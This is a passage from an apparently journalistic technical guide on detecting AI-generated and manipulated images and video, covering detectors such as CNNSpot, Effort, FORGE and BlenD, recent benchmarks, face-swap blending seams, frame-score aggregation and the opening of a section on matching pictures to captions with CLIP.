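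CNNSpot was only 51% to 52% accurate on newer kinds of generator because it classified nearly all of their images as photographs. It correctly identified more than 99% of photographs, but only 3% of images from a latent diffusion model, 5% from another diffusion model and 5% from an open version of DALL-E.

Ojha and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Once a network can reliably detect a mark of ProGAN, its loss is already low, and learning what photographs have in common would lower it little further. "Real" becomes what they call a sink class, which includes every image without the ProGAN mark. Their plot of the network's features supports this explanation, with ProGAN images in one tight cluster and photographs and diffusion images mixed together in another.

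A badly placed cut-off explains only part of CNNSpot's low accuracy. Choosing the best cut-off separately for each of 19 test sets raised its average accuracy from 65% to 76%, but this requires already knowing which images are generated.

### Classifiers on a pretrained encoder

The remedy that Ojha and colleagues proposed was to take features from a network that nobody had trained to spot fakes. They used the image half of CLIP, the caption-matching network that FASA also uses, which had trained on 400 million pairs, and kept its weights frozen. CLIP turns a picture into 768 numbers. One of their classifiers finds the training images whose numbers are most similar and copies their label. The other learns one weight per number, and adds up the results:

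score = sigmoid(*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*f*₇₆₈ + *b*)

Here *f* denotes CLIP's features, *w* the learned weights and *b* a constant, and the sigmoid function maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Because the classifier has so few adjustable parameters, it has little capacity to specialise in detecting ProGAN images.

After training on ProGAN images alone, both classifiers were about 82% accurate or better on images from diffusion models and DALL-E, compared with 53% to 58% for versions of CNNSpot. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a smaller collection of labelled photographs, barely separated real images from generated ones. Retraining all of CLIP on ProGAN images also removed the advantage, with an average accuracy of 61% over the 19 test sets.

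A frozen encoder may lack features that would help with forgeries, while a fully retrained one loses features it already had. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, looked for a middle way, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their method, called Effort, splits each weight matrix in CLIP's attention layers into a sum of simple terms:

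*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + σₙ*u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

Each term measures how far the input points in direction *v*, multiplies that by a strength σ, and writes the result in direction *u*. The *u* directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the *v* directions. Effort freezes the terms with the largest σ, which carry most of what CLIP learned, and trains only those with the smallest. The best version trained one term per matrix, about 190,000 parameters in total, in an encoder with some 300 million.

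The loss includes two penalties that protect the frozen part. The first grows if the trained directions stop being perpendicular to the frozen ones, so that learning about fakes does not overwrite CLIP's existing features. The second grows if the total strength of the trained terms moves away from its original value.

The table gives average accuracy over the same 19 test sets after training only on ProGAN. LoRA is a common way to adapt a large network by adding a small trainable matrix to each frozen matrix.

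| Detector | What training changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | All weights | 65% to 70%, depending on blur and compression in training |
| Ojha and colleagues' weighted sum | One final layer | 81% |
| CLIP, retrained by Yan and colleagues | All weights | 86% |
| CLIP with LoRA | Small added matrices | 91% to 94% |
| Effort | One term per matrix | 95% |

Effort beats the best LoRA version by less than two points, so most of the gain seems to come from changing the encoder only slightly, with the perpendicular directions adding a little more. The figure for fully retrained CLIP is 25 points above the one Ojha and colleagues reported, so training details can matter as much as the method. All the generators in these test sets date from 2022 or earlier.

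The choice of encoder has changed since then. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) compares eight frozen encoders, each paired with the same classifier, on five generators not seen in training. The test images come from GenImage, a large 2023 benchmark in which detectors can exploit differences in file format. The average AUC was 0.88 with CLIP and 0.99 with DINOv3, which is trained without captions to produce matching features for differently cropped or distorted views of the same picture.

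Their results also show that further training can easily make a detector worse. Adapting DINOv3 for a full pass over the training data lowered its AUC on unseen generators from 0.988 to 0.976, while stopping when it did best on a separate collection of images raised it to 0.997. Scores on held-out data from the training collection stayed above 0.99 throughout, so they did not help in deciding when to stop.

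### Rebuilding the picture

Reconstruction methods test whether a particular generator could have made the picture. Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, work in a compressed space. An encoder *E* reduces a picture to a small grid of numbers, and a decoder *D* turns a grid back into pixels. Every image that such a model generates is therefore an output of *D*. To test a picture *x*, a program passes it through both parts and measures what changed:

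error = average over all pixels of |*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))|

Some image generators use a decoder to turn a grid of numbers into a picture, and a matching encoder can turn a picture back into a grid. One way to test a picture is to run it through the encoder and then the decoder, and measure how much it changes. If the picture came from that decoder, some grid reproduces it exactly, and the encoder usually finds one close to it, so the picture changes little. A photograph changes more because it contains sensor noise and fine texture that the decoder cannot reproduce. If generated images typically changed by 2 brightness levels and photographs by 6, a cut-off of 4 would separate them without any training on fakes.

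Researchers have also built trained detectors on this idea. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists DIRE, which uses the error left when a diffusion model rebuilds a picture, and DRCT, which trains on rebuilt pictures.

The method has some weaknesses. A photograph of clear sky is easy to rebuild, so its error is also low. Resizing or recompressing a generated image makes it less like the decoder's output. The test also needs the generator's own decoder, which the makers of closed systems such as GPT Image 2 do not publish. A detector like DRCT avoids the last problem only if what it learned from one decoder carries over to others. In a 2026 test on seven current generators, DRCT caught between 22% and 42% of the fakes from each.

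### Tests on current generators

*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on photographs and on images generated by five open models, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, and two closed ones, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2. With equal numbers of photographs and fakes, the released versions of 16 existing detectors were between 50% and 77% accurate. The detector of Ojha and colleagues caught fewer than 3% of the fakes from each of the seven models.

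A detector's accuracy could depend heavily on which model generated the image. ForgeLens, for example, caught 99% of GPT Image 2 images without flagging any photographs in that part of the test, but it caught none from Nano Banana 2.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen released detectors on 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and as many photographs on matching subjects. Their accuracies were between 39% and 55%. None had an average precision above 0.59, so a better cut-off would not have made them reliable. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop for four detectors from 2026, which scored 92% to 98% on GenImage but 57% to 83% on GPT Image 2 and 72% to 81% on Nano Banana 2. Their collection is small, with 726 fakes per generator, and includes documents, screenshots and local edits as well as natural scenes.

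Both larger studies then retrained the detectors on recent images. Ding and colleagues used 5% of their own collection, covering all 26 generators, while Jiang and colleagues used fakes from Qwen-Image only. The table gives accuracy in percent. LTD classifies images by how their features change between the middle layers of a pretrained encoder, and NPR by the relations that up-sampling leaves between neighbouring pixels. MAFDNet is Ding and colleagues' own detector.

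| Detector | AIGI-26, as released | DailyBench, as released | AIGI-26, trained on AIGI-26 | DailyBench, trained on AIGI-26 | DailyBench, trained on Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 52.8 | not tested | 84.8 | 66.1 | not tested |
| Ojha and colleagues | 52.9 | 49.8 | 78.5 | 52.9 | 79.0 |
| NPR | 51.8 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 89.0 |
| Effort | 47.6 | 60.2 | 70.3 | 53.3 | 91.2 |
| LTD | 50.0 | 56.0 | 87.1 | 51.9 | 92.8 |
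| MAFDNet | not applicable | not tested | 88.5 | 69.8 | not tested |

A detector's average accuracy doesn't show whether it tends to flag real photographs or miss fakes. On DailyBench, the detector Effort wrongly flagged about 60% of the photographs and caught at least 69% of the fakes from each generator. On AIGI-26, it wrongly flagged only 14% of the photographs but caught only 9% of the fakes. The two teams may have used different released weights or prepared the files differently. Either way, a journalist could not have predicted one result from the other.

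Giakoumoglou and colleagues report the best figures on generators not seen in training. Their DINOv3 detector, FOX, had an average AUC of 0.974 on 14 of them, and 0.907 on GPT Image 2. AUC does not depend on the cut-off for labelling an image as generated, so these figures are not comparable with the accuracies in the table.

### More generators, matched pairs or regular retraining

One way to help detectors recognise images from new generators is to train them on many existing ones, in the hope that the new generators will leave some of the same marks. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, cite the Community Forensics project, which collected images from thousands of models and found that detectors generalise better when trained on more, and more varied, generators.

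The scores in the table above can be misleading on their own. LTD trained on 26 generators scored 52% on DailyBench, while LTD trained on Qwen-Image alone scored 93%. The 26-generator version caught 94% of the fakes but also flagged 90% of the photographs as fake. The photographs in both benchmarks come from the same large web collection, but they were prepared differently. DailyBench's photographs are all 512 by 512 pixels, while its fakes vary in size. If the photographs in the Qwen-Image training set were prepared the same way as DailyBench's, part of the 93% may reflect traces of resizing. The version trained on Qwen-Image scored only 60% on images collected from the web.

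If the photographs in a training set are mostly landscapes and the fakes are mostly portraits, a network can learn to tell them apart by subject and ignore the traces of generation. Matching photographs and fakes by caption removes that shortcut. A stricter method makes each fake from a photograph, for instance by passing it through a diffusion model's encoder and decoder, so that the two share subject, framing and size and differ mainly in the traces the decoder leaves.

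Training detectors on closely matched real and fake images has had mixed results. Jiang and colleagues tested the released versions of three such detectors. DDA, which aligns real and fake images in both pixels and frequencies, scored 68%, Aligned 61% and B-Free 53%. Effort, also in its released version, scored 60% without such matching, so matching gave no consistent advantage. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' tests, however, B-Free was the best of the released detectors, with an average AUC of 0.933 across the 14 generators, though only 0.73 on GPT Image 2. Careful matching seems to improve how well a detector ranks images more reliably than it improves the cut-off between real and fake, and it does not make up for training on fakes that are several years old.

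Regular retraining produced the largest gains. Every released detector in the table improved on AIGI-26 after training on part of that collection, and the four that Jiang and colleagues retrained on Qwen-Image improved on DailyBench, in most cases by 20 points or more. But after training on AIGI-26, NPR, Effort and LTD were less accurate on DailyBench than their released versions had been. Retraining can also make older designs competitive. CNNSpot missed nearly all diffusion images in 2023, mainly because its training data lacked them. When Di Chiara, Teglia and Amerini (2026), in *LITE*, trained several detectors on the same 18,000 images, CNNSpot was right 95% of the time, ahead of the frozen-CLIP method at 90%.

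Miyachi and Uys, whose company BitMind sells a detector, describe a way to retrain detectors routinely. Participants in an open competition earn rewards for supplying new fakes or for submitting detectors that catch them, and the company uses the results to build dated versions of its product. On images from generators that were missing from an older version's training, AUC rose from 0.842 for that version to 0.902 for the newest. Because the newest version may have trained on some of those generators, the gain measures the value of keeping training up to date and is little evidence of how the product would perform on a future generator.

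### Which cues last

Researchers disagree about whether low-level traces will remain useful. Giakoumoglou and colleagues argue that better generators learn to imitate the high-frequency traces some detectors rely on, and that resizing or compression destroys these traces. Zhang and colleagues also consider the artifacts of current generators much weaker than those of older ones. This view is consistent with the absence of the GAN pattern from diffusion spectra and with the failures of released detectors on new models. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' comparison, SPAI, which looks for images with unusual spectra, had an average AUC of 0.81. Retraining on the same data raised SPAI's average to 0.83 and FOX's to 0.97.

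Ding and colleagues found usable traces in all 26 generators they tested. Their detector, MAFDNet, is a small network with about a million weights and no pretrained encoder. It applies fixed filters to the picture, including some of the steganalysis filters that localisation networks use. Others measure the error left by shrinking and re-enlarging the picture, and the differences between colour channels. A separate branch summarises the Fourier spectrum in 16 rings and four directions. MAFDNet beat detectors more than 400 times its size, and removing any one group of filters lowered its accuracy by at least five points. Average precision was lowest for ERNIE-Image, at 0.835, and highest for GPT Image 1.5, at 0.999, so traces do not simply fade as generators improve.

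In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the detector NPR was about 98% accurate on latent diffusion images after training only on ProGAN images. Like GANs, diffusion models enlarge small grids, and NPR detects the effect of this on neighbouring pixels, even though Ojha and colleagues saw no pattern in the average spectrum.

The AIGI-26 result should be discounted somewhat. Ding and colleagues saved every image as a JPEG to remove differences in format, but most of their photographs came from the web and had probably already been JPEG-compressed, while newly generated images may not have been. MAFDNet's filters could respond to that difference as well as to traces of the generators. This might explain part of its fall from 88.5% to 69.8% on DailyBench, where it flagged a quarter of the photographs as generated.

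The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ding and colleagues trained and tested on the same generators, so their result shows that each new model leaves traces. The failures of released detectors show that those traces differ from one model to the next. A detector can use a generator's traces only after someone has collected images from that generator.

Even a retrained detector works only if the traces it relies on survive until the image reaches the newsroom. After retraining on Qwen-Image, NPR and Effort were 89% and 91% accurate on clean files. When Jiang and colleagues compressed the images heavily, at JPEG quality 50, Effort's accuracy fell to 86% and NPR's to 68%. Blurring had surprisingly little effect on either, which suggests that NPR does not depend only on the finest detail. Zhang and colleagues shrank, blurred and recompressed all their images before training a detector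 that combines texture with the edges of letters and table lines. It was 95% accurate on natural scenes from GPT Image 2 and 88% on documents, so enough evidence survived for a detector trained on that generator's images.

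## Detecting manipulated and generated video

A detector can compare consecutive frames of a video as well as search single frames for traces of manipulation or generation. Many of the best-known face-manipulation detectors only score each frame separately and average the scores.

### How a face swap is made

*FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepFakes, an early face-swapping program, works. If someone uses it to put an actor's face on a minister giving a speech, each step of the process can leave a cue that the video was manipulated.

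1. A face detector finds the minister's face in each frame. Tracking often fails when a head turns more than about 45 degrees or a hand covers the face, so the minister's own face may reappear for a moment.
2. The program crops the face, then turns and scales it until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. This resampling overwrites the camera's noise pattern, and alignment errors can leave features slightly out of place.
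3. A neural network draws the new face. During training, one encoder learns to compress pictures of both people, and a separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face. The program then compresses the minister's face and passes the result to the actor's decoder, which draws the actor with the minister's pose and expression. The decoder can leave up-sampling marks like those in generated images.
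4. The program pastes the new face into the frame and smooths the join, which leaves a seam.

Many tools make the paste by alpha blending, a weighted average of the new face and the original frame:

blended pixel = *m* × face pixel + (1 − *m*) × original pixel

The mask value *m* is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along the edge. If the generated skin has a brightness of 140 and the minister's skin 120, the pixels across the edge might run 140, 135, 130, 125, 120, which looks smooth. Blending is harder to hide in the noise, because an equal mix of two unrelated noise patterns of the same strength has only about 71% of that strength. A thin ring around the face therefore has less noise than the skin on either side.

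*Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) proposes looking for the boundary where an altered face is blended into the original image, instead of the artifacts left by the network that generated the face. Detectors trained on those artifacts were nearly perfect on familiar tools and much worse on unfamiliar ones, but almost every tool at the time used blending as its last step.

### Training on self-made blends

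A detector that looks for seams doesn't need real face swaps as training examples, because a short program can make seams. Some researchers pasted one person's face onto a photograph of another. Such blends contain a mismatch of identity as well as a seam, according to *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?* (2024). Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, did without the other person. Their method starts from one genuine picture:

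1. Make two copies and slightly change one of them, for example by shifting its colours, sharpening it or lowering its resolution.
2. Slightly resize and move the copy that will supply the face, so that its features no longer line up with the other copy.
3. Draw a mask around the face, distort its outline at random and blur its edge.
4. Blend the two copies using the mask.

The self-blended image shows the same person with the same expression, but it has four flaws common in face swaps: misplaced features, a seam, a colour mismatch and a difference in fine detail. Shiohara and Yamasaki trained an ordinary image classifier on genuine video frames and their self-blends. Its AUC was 0.93 on Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity face swaps, while the best of the detectors that compare frames had an AUC of 0.87. On the public test set of the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which contains many compressed,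 shrunken and noisy videos, the classifier's AUC was only 0.72.

Detectors trained on real face swaps may also have learned to detect blending seams. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, tested several recent detectors on genuine pictures and self-blends, which contain no generated pixels. Two of them had an average AUC above 0.97, although neither had been trained on self-blends. The team then retrained a network on face swaps plus self-blends labelled as authentic, so that a seam no longer indicated a fake. Its average AUC on 15 datasets fell from 0.89 to 0.83, whereas labelling the same self-blends as fake raised it to 0.91.

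In another test, the team brightened the face in genuine videos and pasted it back. The detector GenD separated edited faces from unedited ones with an AUC above 0.96 after a 10% change if the pasted face had a sharp edge, but the change had to be about 60% to reach that AUC if the edge was blurred. Legitimate retouching could therefore set off a detector like GenD, just as it can set off a localisation network.

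Yermakov and colleagues also trained a detector, BlenD, on 25,000 genuine pictures and their self-blends. Its average AUC on the 15 datasets was 0.91, the highest in their comparison. It did much worse on fakes in which nothing had been pasted. Its AUC was 0.55 on videos from LivePortrait, which animates a whole portrait, and between 0.62 and 0.78 on four other sets of such fakes. On Diff2Lip, which pastes the redrawn face back into the frame, its AUC was 0.98.

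### Why near-perfect scores on FaceForensics++ say little

Much of this work uses a dataset that Rössler and colleagues built. They took 1,000 YouTube videos, about 510,000 frames, and altered them with automated editing tools. The later version has 4,000 manipulated videos made with four methods. DeepFakes and FaceSwap replace a person's identity, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures change expressions. The team saved the videos at several compression levels, because social networks compress uploads, and supplied masks marking the altered pixels. When 143 people judged single frames, they were right 71% of the time on frames from lightly compressed videos and 61% on frames from heavily compressed ones.

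Detectors passed that level long ago. Shiohara and Yamasaki's classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in 2022. Rana and Sung's *DYMAPIA* (2026) reports accuracy above 99% on both FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF with a classifier of fewer than 14,000 weights.

These scores are no longer very informative, because the test is narrow. The editing tools date from 2019 or earlier, and the faces are nearly frontal and unobstructed, since the team removed videos on which the tools would fail. The manipulations blend an altered face into a real frame, so a network can do well by finding the seams. A network that Yermakov and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ had an AUC of 0.97 on that dataset's test videos but 0.72 on the second version of DeepSpeak, a newer collection. A mediocre score can be just as misleading. The image detector that Miyachi and Uys tested had an AUC of only 0.81 on FaceForensics++, but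 0.95 on DF40, which covers 40 manipulation methods. Yermakov and colleagues want researchers to stop training on FaceForensics++ alone.

### Cues that single frames lack

Early face-swapping programs drew each frame separately, so small inconsistencies between frames show up as flicker. If the edge of a real jaw moves steadily across the picture, at pixel positions 100, 102, 104 and 106, its steps are 2, 2 and 2, and the changes between steps are both 0. A swapped jaw at 100, 103, 103 and 107 covers almost the same distance, but its steps are 3, 0 and 4, so the changes are −3 and 4, which a viewer may see as a slight tremble or not notice at all.

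Detectors often measure motion with optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. DYMAPIA uses it to mark parts of the face that move implausibly. FTCN, one of the detectors Shiohara and Yamasaki compared, instead uses filters that cover a single position in the picture but several moments in time, which pushes the network towards changes over time and away from textures.

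Older detectors looked for missing blinks, odd eye movements or the faint colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin. The survey *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) attributes their early success to generators that modelled single frames better than behaviour over time. Newer generators handle motion better, and compression or poor lighting can also hide a pulse.

Detectors can also check whether the mouth matches the speech. Lips close for the sounds p, b and m, so a mouth that stays open through "problem" doesn't fit the soundtrack. A common kind of detector turns a short stretch of sound and the matching frames of the mouth into two lists of numbers. It is trained to make the lists similar for genuine pairs and different for pairs shifted in time. LipForensics looks for irregular mouth movements without using sound, and builds on a network trained to read lips.

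Broadcasters often lay an interpreter's voice over a speaker, so a mismatch between sound and picture is weak evidence of deception in news. A match is also becoming weak evidence of authenticity, because some models now generate synchronised sound and picture together.

A detector can use a well-known person's habits of movement to spot fakes. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, collected genuine footage of politicians such as Barack Obama. A program tracked 20 features in each 10-second clip, including brow movements, the gap between the lips and the tilt of the head. It then calculated how closely each pair of features rose and fell together, giving 190 correlations per clip. A politician who usually lowers his head when he frowns would have a strong correlation between those two features. A classifier trained only on genuine clips learned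 each person's normal range and flagged clips outside it.

The method could detect a video in which an impersonator's performance has been transferred to a politician's face, because the movements remain the impersonator's. But people move differently in prepared speeches and interviews, and the method needs plenty of footage of the person, so it can't help with an unknown witness at a protest.

### Video altered in one place or for a few seconds

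Many edits leave most of a video authentic. A lip-sync tool may change only the mouth, and other tools can remove an object from a street or replace a few words of a speech.

How well detectors identify lip-synced video depends heavily on how the lip-sync tool works. Across the six detectors that Yermakov and colleagues compared, the average AUC was 0.90 on Diff2Lip and 0.78 on LatentSync. Compression makes detection harder because lip-syncing alters only a small region, whose traces are erased first, according to *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era*.

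Face detectors examine only faces, so they miss edits such as a removed vehicle or an added fire. The survey lists tools for such edits, including ProPainter, which removes an object and fills the gap consistently from frame to frame. Removing an object may leave a detectable boundary, but changing the weather or lighting of a whole scene may not. A still-image localisation network can process individual frames, but it will probably do worse on compressed video than on the photographs it was trained on.

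Other datasets contain videos altered for only part of their length. Liu and colleagues list LAV-DF, with 99,873 manipulated videos, and AV-Deepfake1M, with 860,039. Often the change affects only a word or short phrase and the matching frames. One label for a whole video gives little information in such cases, so a detector has to score each moment. IoU can be computed over time as it is over pixels. If someone altered seconds 40 to 46 and the detector marks seconds 42 to 48, the two stretches overlap for 4 seconds and together cover 8, so the IoU is 0.5.

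### Fully generated video

A fully generated video has no seam, because the model produced every pixel. Detectors have to rely on traces left by the generator and on errors in motion. Like image detectors, they struggle with unfamiliar generators. *SpecSem-Net* (2026) criticises popular test sets for relying on older generators. Its own set has 1,000 authentic videos and 200 from each of five recent systems: Sora, Kling, Hailuo, Veo and Wan.

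Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, examined why detectors fail on new generators. They trained a detector on videos from ten generators, froze it, and tested whether its internal features revealed which generator had made a video. With only five labelled examples per generator, a simple classifier identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 10% by guessing. Much of what the detector had learned was evidently specific to those ten generators.

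Their remedy, FORGE, disturbs this information during training. An encoder divides eight frames into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called a token. For each token, the program estimates how much it matters for naming the generator, *g*, and for deciding between real and generated, *d*:

priority = *g* − α × *d*

With α at 0.75, a token with *g* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.8 has a priority of 0.3, while one with *g* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1 has a priority of 0.625. FORGE distorts the 10% of tokens with the highest priority, in the direction that most confuses a classifier that identifies generators. The detector must classify the video correctly with and without the distortion. Choosing tokens by *g* alone gave an average accuracy of 89.0%, no better than the 89.1% from ordinary training, presumably because some of those tokens also contain evidence that a video is generated.

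FORGE averaged 93.9% accuracy across 29 test sets that were not in its training data. It scored 98% on Kling 2.6 and 95% on Veo 3, but 75% on Sora 2. If the Sora 2 set had equal numbers of real and generated videos, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that FORGE detected only about half of the generated videos and wrongly flagged about 2% of the real ones. Average accuracy was 91.9% after excluding test sets from generators related to those used in training.

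Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, ran a test much closer to news. Their benchmark, RA-Bench, has 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. They gave each clip's first frame and a written description to nine video generators, five of them commercial, much as someone might animate a genuine news photograph, and collected 16,056 generated clips. They saved real and generated clips with the same video codec and removed the sound so that detectors couldn't rely on those differences.

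Seven existing detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99 on earlier benchmarks, but on RA-Bench their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. The table gives results for the commercial generators. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real clips and the share of generated clips that the model judged correctly, so 50% is no better than guessing.

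| Generator | Average AUC of seven detectors | Highest AUC and detector | Gemini's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Horse | 0.49 | 0.65 (ForgeLens) | 62.5% |
| Runway | 0.44 | 0.60 (ForgeLens) | 67.8% |
| Kling | 0.49 | 0.67 (ReStraV) | 60.1% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.48 | 0.61 (DeCoF) | 54.3% |
| Hailuo | 0.54 | 0.63 (DeCoF) | 59.9% |

Each detector's cut-off was set to flag 5% of real clips. At that setting, the seven detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 6.4% of the clips from each commercial generator. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would have caught 5%. Human reviewers recognised 53% of the commercial clips as generated, but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0.

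Skyra, a vision-language model trained to detect generated video, at first seemed better, with a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. But its prompt includes a time stamp for each frame, and in its training data, whether a clip ended at exactly 5.00 seconds was correlated with whether it was labeled real or generated. When Liang and colleagues fixed the length of clips from one generator, Wan2.2, at about five seconds, the share of those clips that Skyra detected rose from 34% to 96%. When they replaced the time stamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, Skyra's balanced accuracy over all nine generators fell to 54%.

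FORGE's results are hard to reconcile with RA-Bench's because FORGE's 29 test sets don't include RA-Bench. Both papers include results for two detectors, DeCoF and D3. DeCoF averaged 84% accuracy in FORGE's tests, after training on the same ten generators, but its AUC on the commercial generators in RA-Bench was between 0.55 and 0.63. D3 averaged 70% in FORGE's tests, and its AUC on those commercial generators was between 0.24 and 0.50. Newer training data may explain part of the gap. The real videos in FORGE's tests also all came from one collection, so differences in subject or format may have helped the detectors tell them from the generated ones. RA-Bench is probably a better indication of how detectors would perform on a faked news clip, because each of its fakes starts from the same frame as a real video.

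Videos generated from a real picture were also harder to detect in other tests. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes a detector that combines colour, frequency and motion. On an outside dataset, it was 97% accurate on the "Stable video" category but only 37% accurate on videos that Stable Video Diffusion had made from still images. Liang and colleagues used Wan2.2 to generate videos from text alone, from text and a real first frame, and from text and real first and last frames. Five versions of vision-language detectors caught on average 71%, 43% and 28% of these videos, respectively. The performance of the seven other detectors did not decline steadily in this way, and their average AUC was at most 0.51 in all three settings.

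### From frame scores to a verdict

Whatever the cue, a program usually has to combine many scores into one. Suppose someone alters 6 seconds of a 300-second video. A detector scores each altered second 0.9 and every other second 0.1. The mean is

(6 × 0.9 + 294 × 0.1) / 300 = 0.116

which is almost the same as the 0.1 of an entirely authentic video. The maximum is 0.9, which finds the edit, but it also finds every mistake. If a detector wrongly gives a high score to 1% of authentic seconds, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 300 seconds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. For a 10-second clip it is about 10%. Neighbouring frames tend to produce the same errors, so the real figure for a long video would be lower, but it still rises with length.

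Other rules fall between these two. The table applies several of them to the altered video and to an authentic one in which a single second wrongly scores 0.9.

| Rule | Altered for 6 seconds | Authentic, one false score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all seconds | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Share of seconds above 0.5 (majority vote) | 2% | 0.3% |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the ten highest seconds | 0.58 | 0.18 |
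| Highest 6-second average, with a new window every 3 seconds | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.23 |

The sliding window does best here because its length matches the edit. A 1-second edit would score 0.23, the same as the false alarm. No window length suits every edit, and someone has to choose the cut-off using authentic videos of similar length.

Most published tests combine results across frames in ways that hide short edits. Yermakov and colleagues, like Shiohara and Yamasaki, average over 32 evenly spaced frames. *Mind the Rift* (2026) takes a majority vote when it tests image detectors on video. These rules make sense for benchmarks where the whole clip is fake, but they can fail on a long speech with one altered sentence.

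Sampling can also miss a brief edit. With 32 evenly spaced frames from 300 seconds, the frames are 9.4 seconds apart, so there is a 36% chance that none of them falls within the altered 6 seconds. With eight frames, as in FORGE, the chance is 84%. Liang and colleagues tried choosing eight frames differently, with four spread over the clip and four around the moment of greatest change. This raised the average AUC of five detectors by only one point out of 100, but their fakes were generated throughout, so the result is weak evidence about brief edits.

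The commercial system that Miyachi and Uys describe samples about 16 frames, scores them in groups and gives more weight to confident scores. If confidence means distance from 0.5, the weighting wouldn't help in the example, because 0.1 and 0.9 would get equal weight. Another mode covers the whole video with overlapping windows, but the company's published results don't use it. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of videos that circulated online, the standard mode had an AUC of 0.82. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of authentic videos, it caught 24% of the fakes.

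A graph of the scores over time is more useful to a journalist than any single number, because it shows which seconds to examine and whether a high score lasts for a whole spoken sentence or only for one blurred frame.

### What news footage adds

News video differs from most test clips in ways that can affect a detector's score. Captions, logos and banners may cause false alarms in video detectors, as they may in still-image detectors. GenD is sensitive to a brightened face, which suggests that a subtitle across a speaker's chin could also cause a false alarm, though the brightening experiment didn't include subtitles.

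Split screens join pictures from different cameras, so a detector that examines the full frame can misclassify the line between them as a splice. They also make each face smaller. Resizing a frame from 1,920 to 224 pixels wide shrinks a 200-pixel-wide face to about 23 pixels, which removes most of its fine detail.

When a video shows several people, Shiohara and Yamasaki's program scores every face and keeps the highest score for each frame. Their classifier's AUC was 0.85 on FFIW, a dataset of scenes with several people. Keeping the highest score finds one altered face in a group, but each added face raises the chance of a false alarm. If the chance is 2% for each face, it is nearly 10% for a frame with five faces, assuming independent errors. Averaging each person's scores over time before taking the highest would remove many brief errors. When the program finds no face, it assigns the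 video a score of 0.5, so it cannot help judge whether footage of an explosion is real.

People also film a screen with a phone and post the result. The phone adds its own sensor noise and compression, and blurs or replaces many of the traces in the original. A detector of fully generated video may then receive a file that a camera did record. When Liang and colleagues simulated how videos spread on social media, the average share of fakes that the five versions of vision-language detectors caught fell from 46% to 1.4%.

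A brief edit is easier to find in a short clip because it fills more of the video. However, a short clip has less motion to analyse, and a four-second clip is too short for the 10-second measurements that Agarwal and colleagues used. If the clip comes from a longer broadcast, finding the full recording gives the detector more material and may also show what the excerpt left out.

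## Checking a picture against the words published with it

None of the detectors described so far could have caught the Moscow airport footage published under the Brussels headline, because the footage was genuine. A program can catch such a case only by checking whether the picture and the words fit together, or by finding where else the picture has appeared.

### How a network learns which caption belongs to which picture

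Programs that compare pictures with text usually build on CLIP or a similar network. CLIP has the picture encoder that Ojha and colleagues used and a text encoder for captions, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together so that a picture and its own caption would have similar lists.

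At each training step, the program takes a batch of *N* pairs and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. Of these *N*² combinations, *N* are real pairs and the rest are wrong. In a simplified form of the formula in *VeCLIP* (2023), the contrastive loss for picture *i* is

loss*ᵢ* = −ln [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ / τ) ]

Here *s*ᵢₖ is the cosine similarity between picture *i* and caption *k*, which is 1 if their lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The sum runs over all *N* captions in the batch, and *s*ᵢᵢ is the picture's similarity to its own caption. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP's training starts with τ at 0.07 and adjusts it along with the weights.

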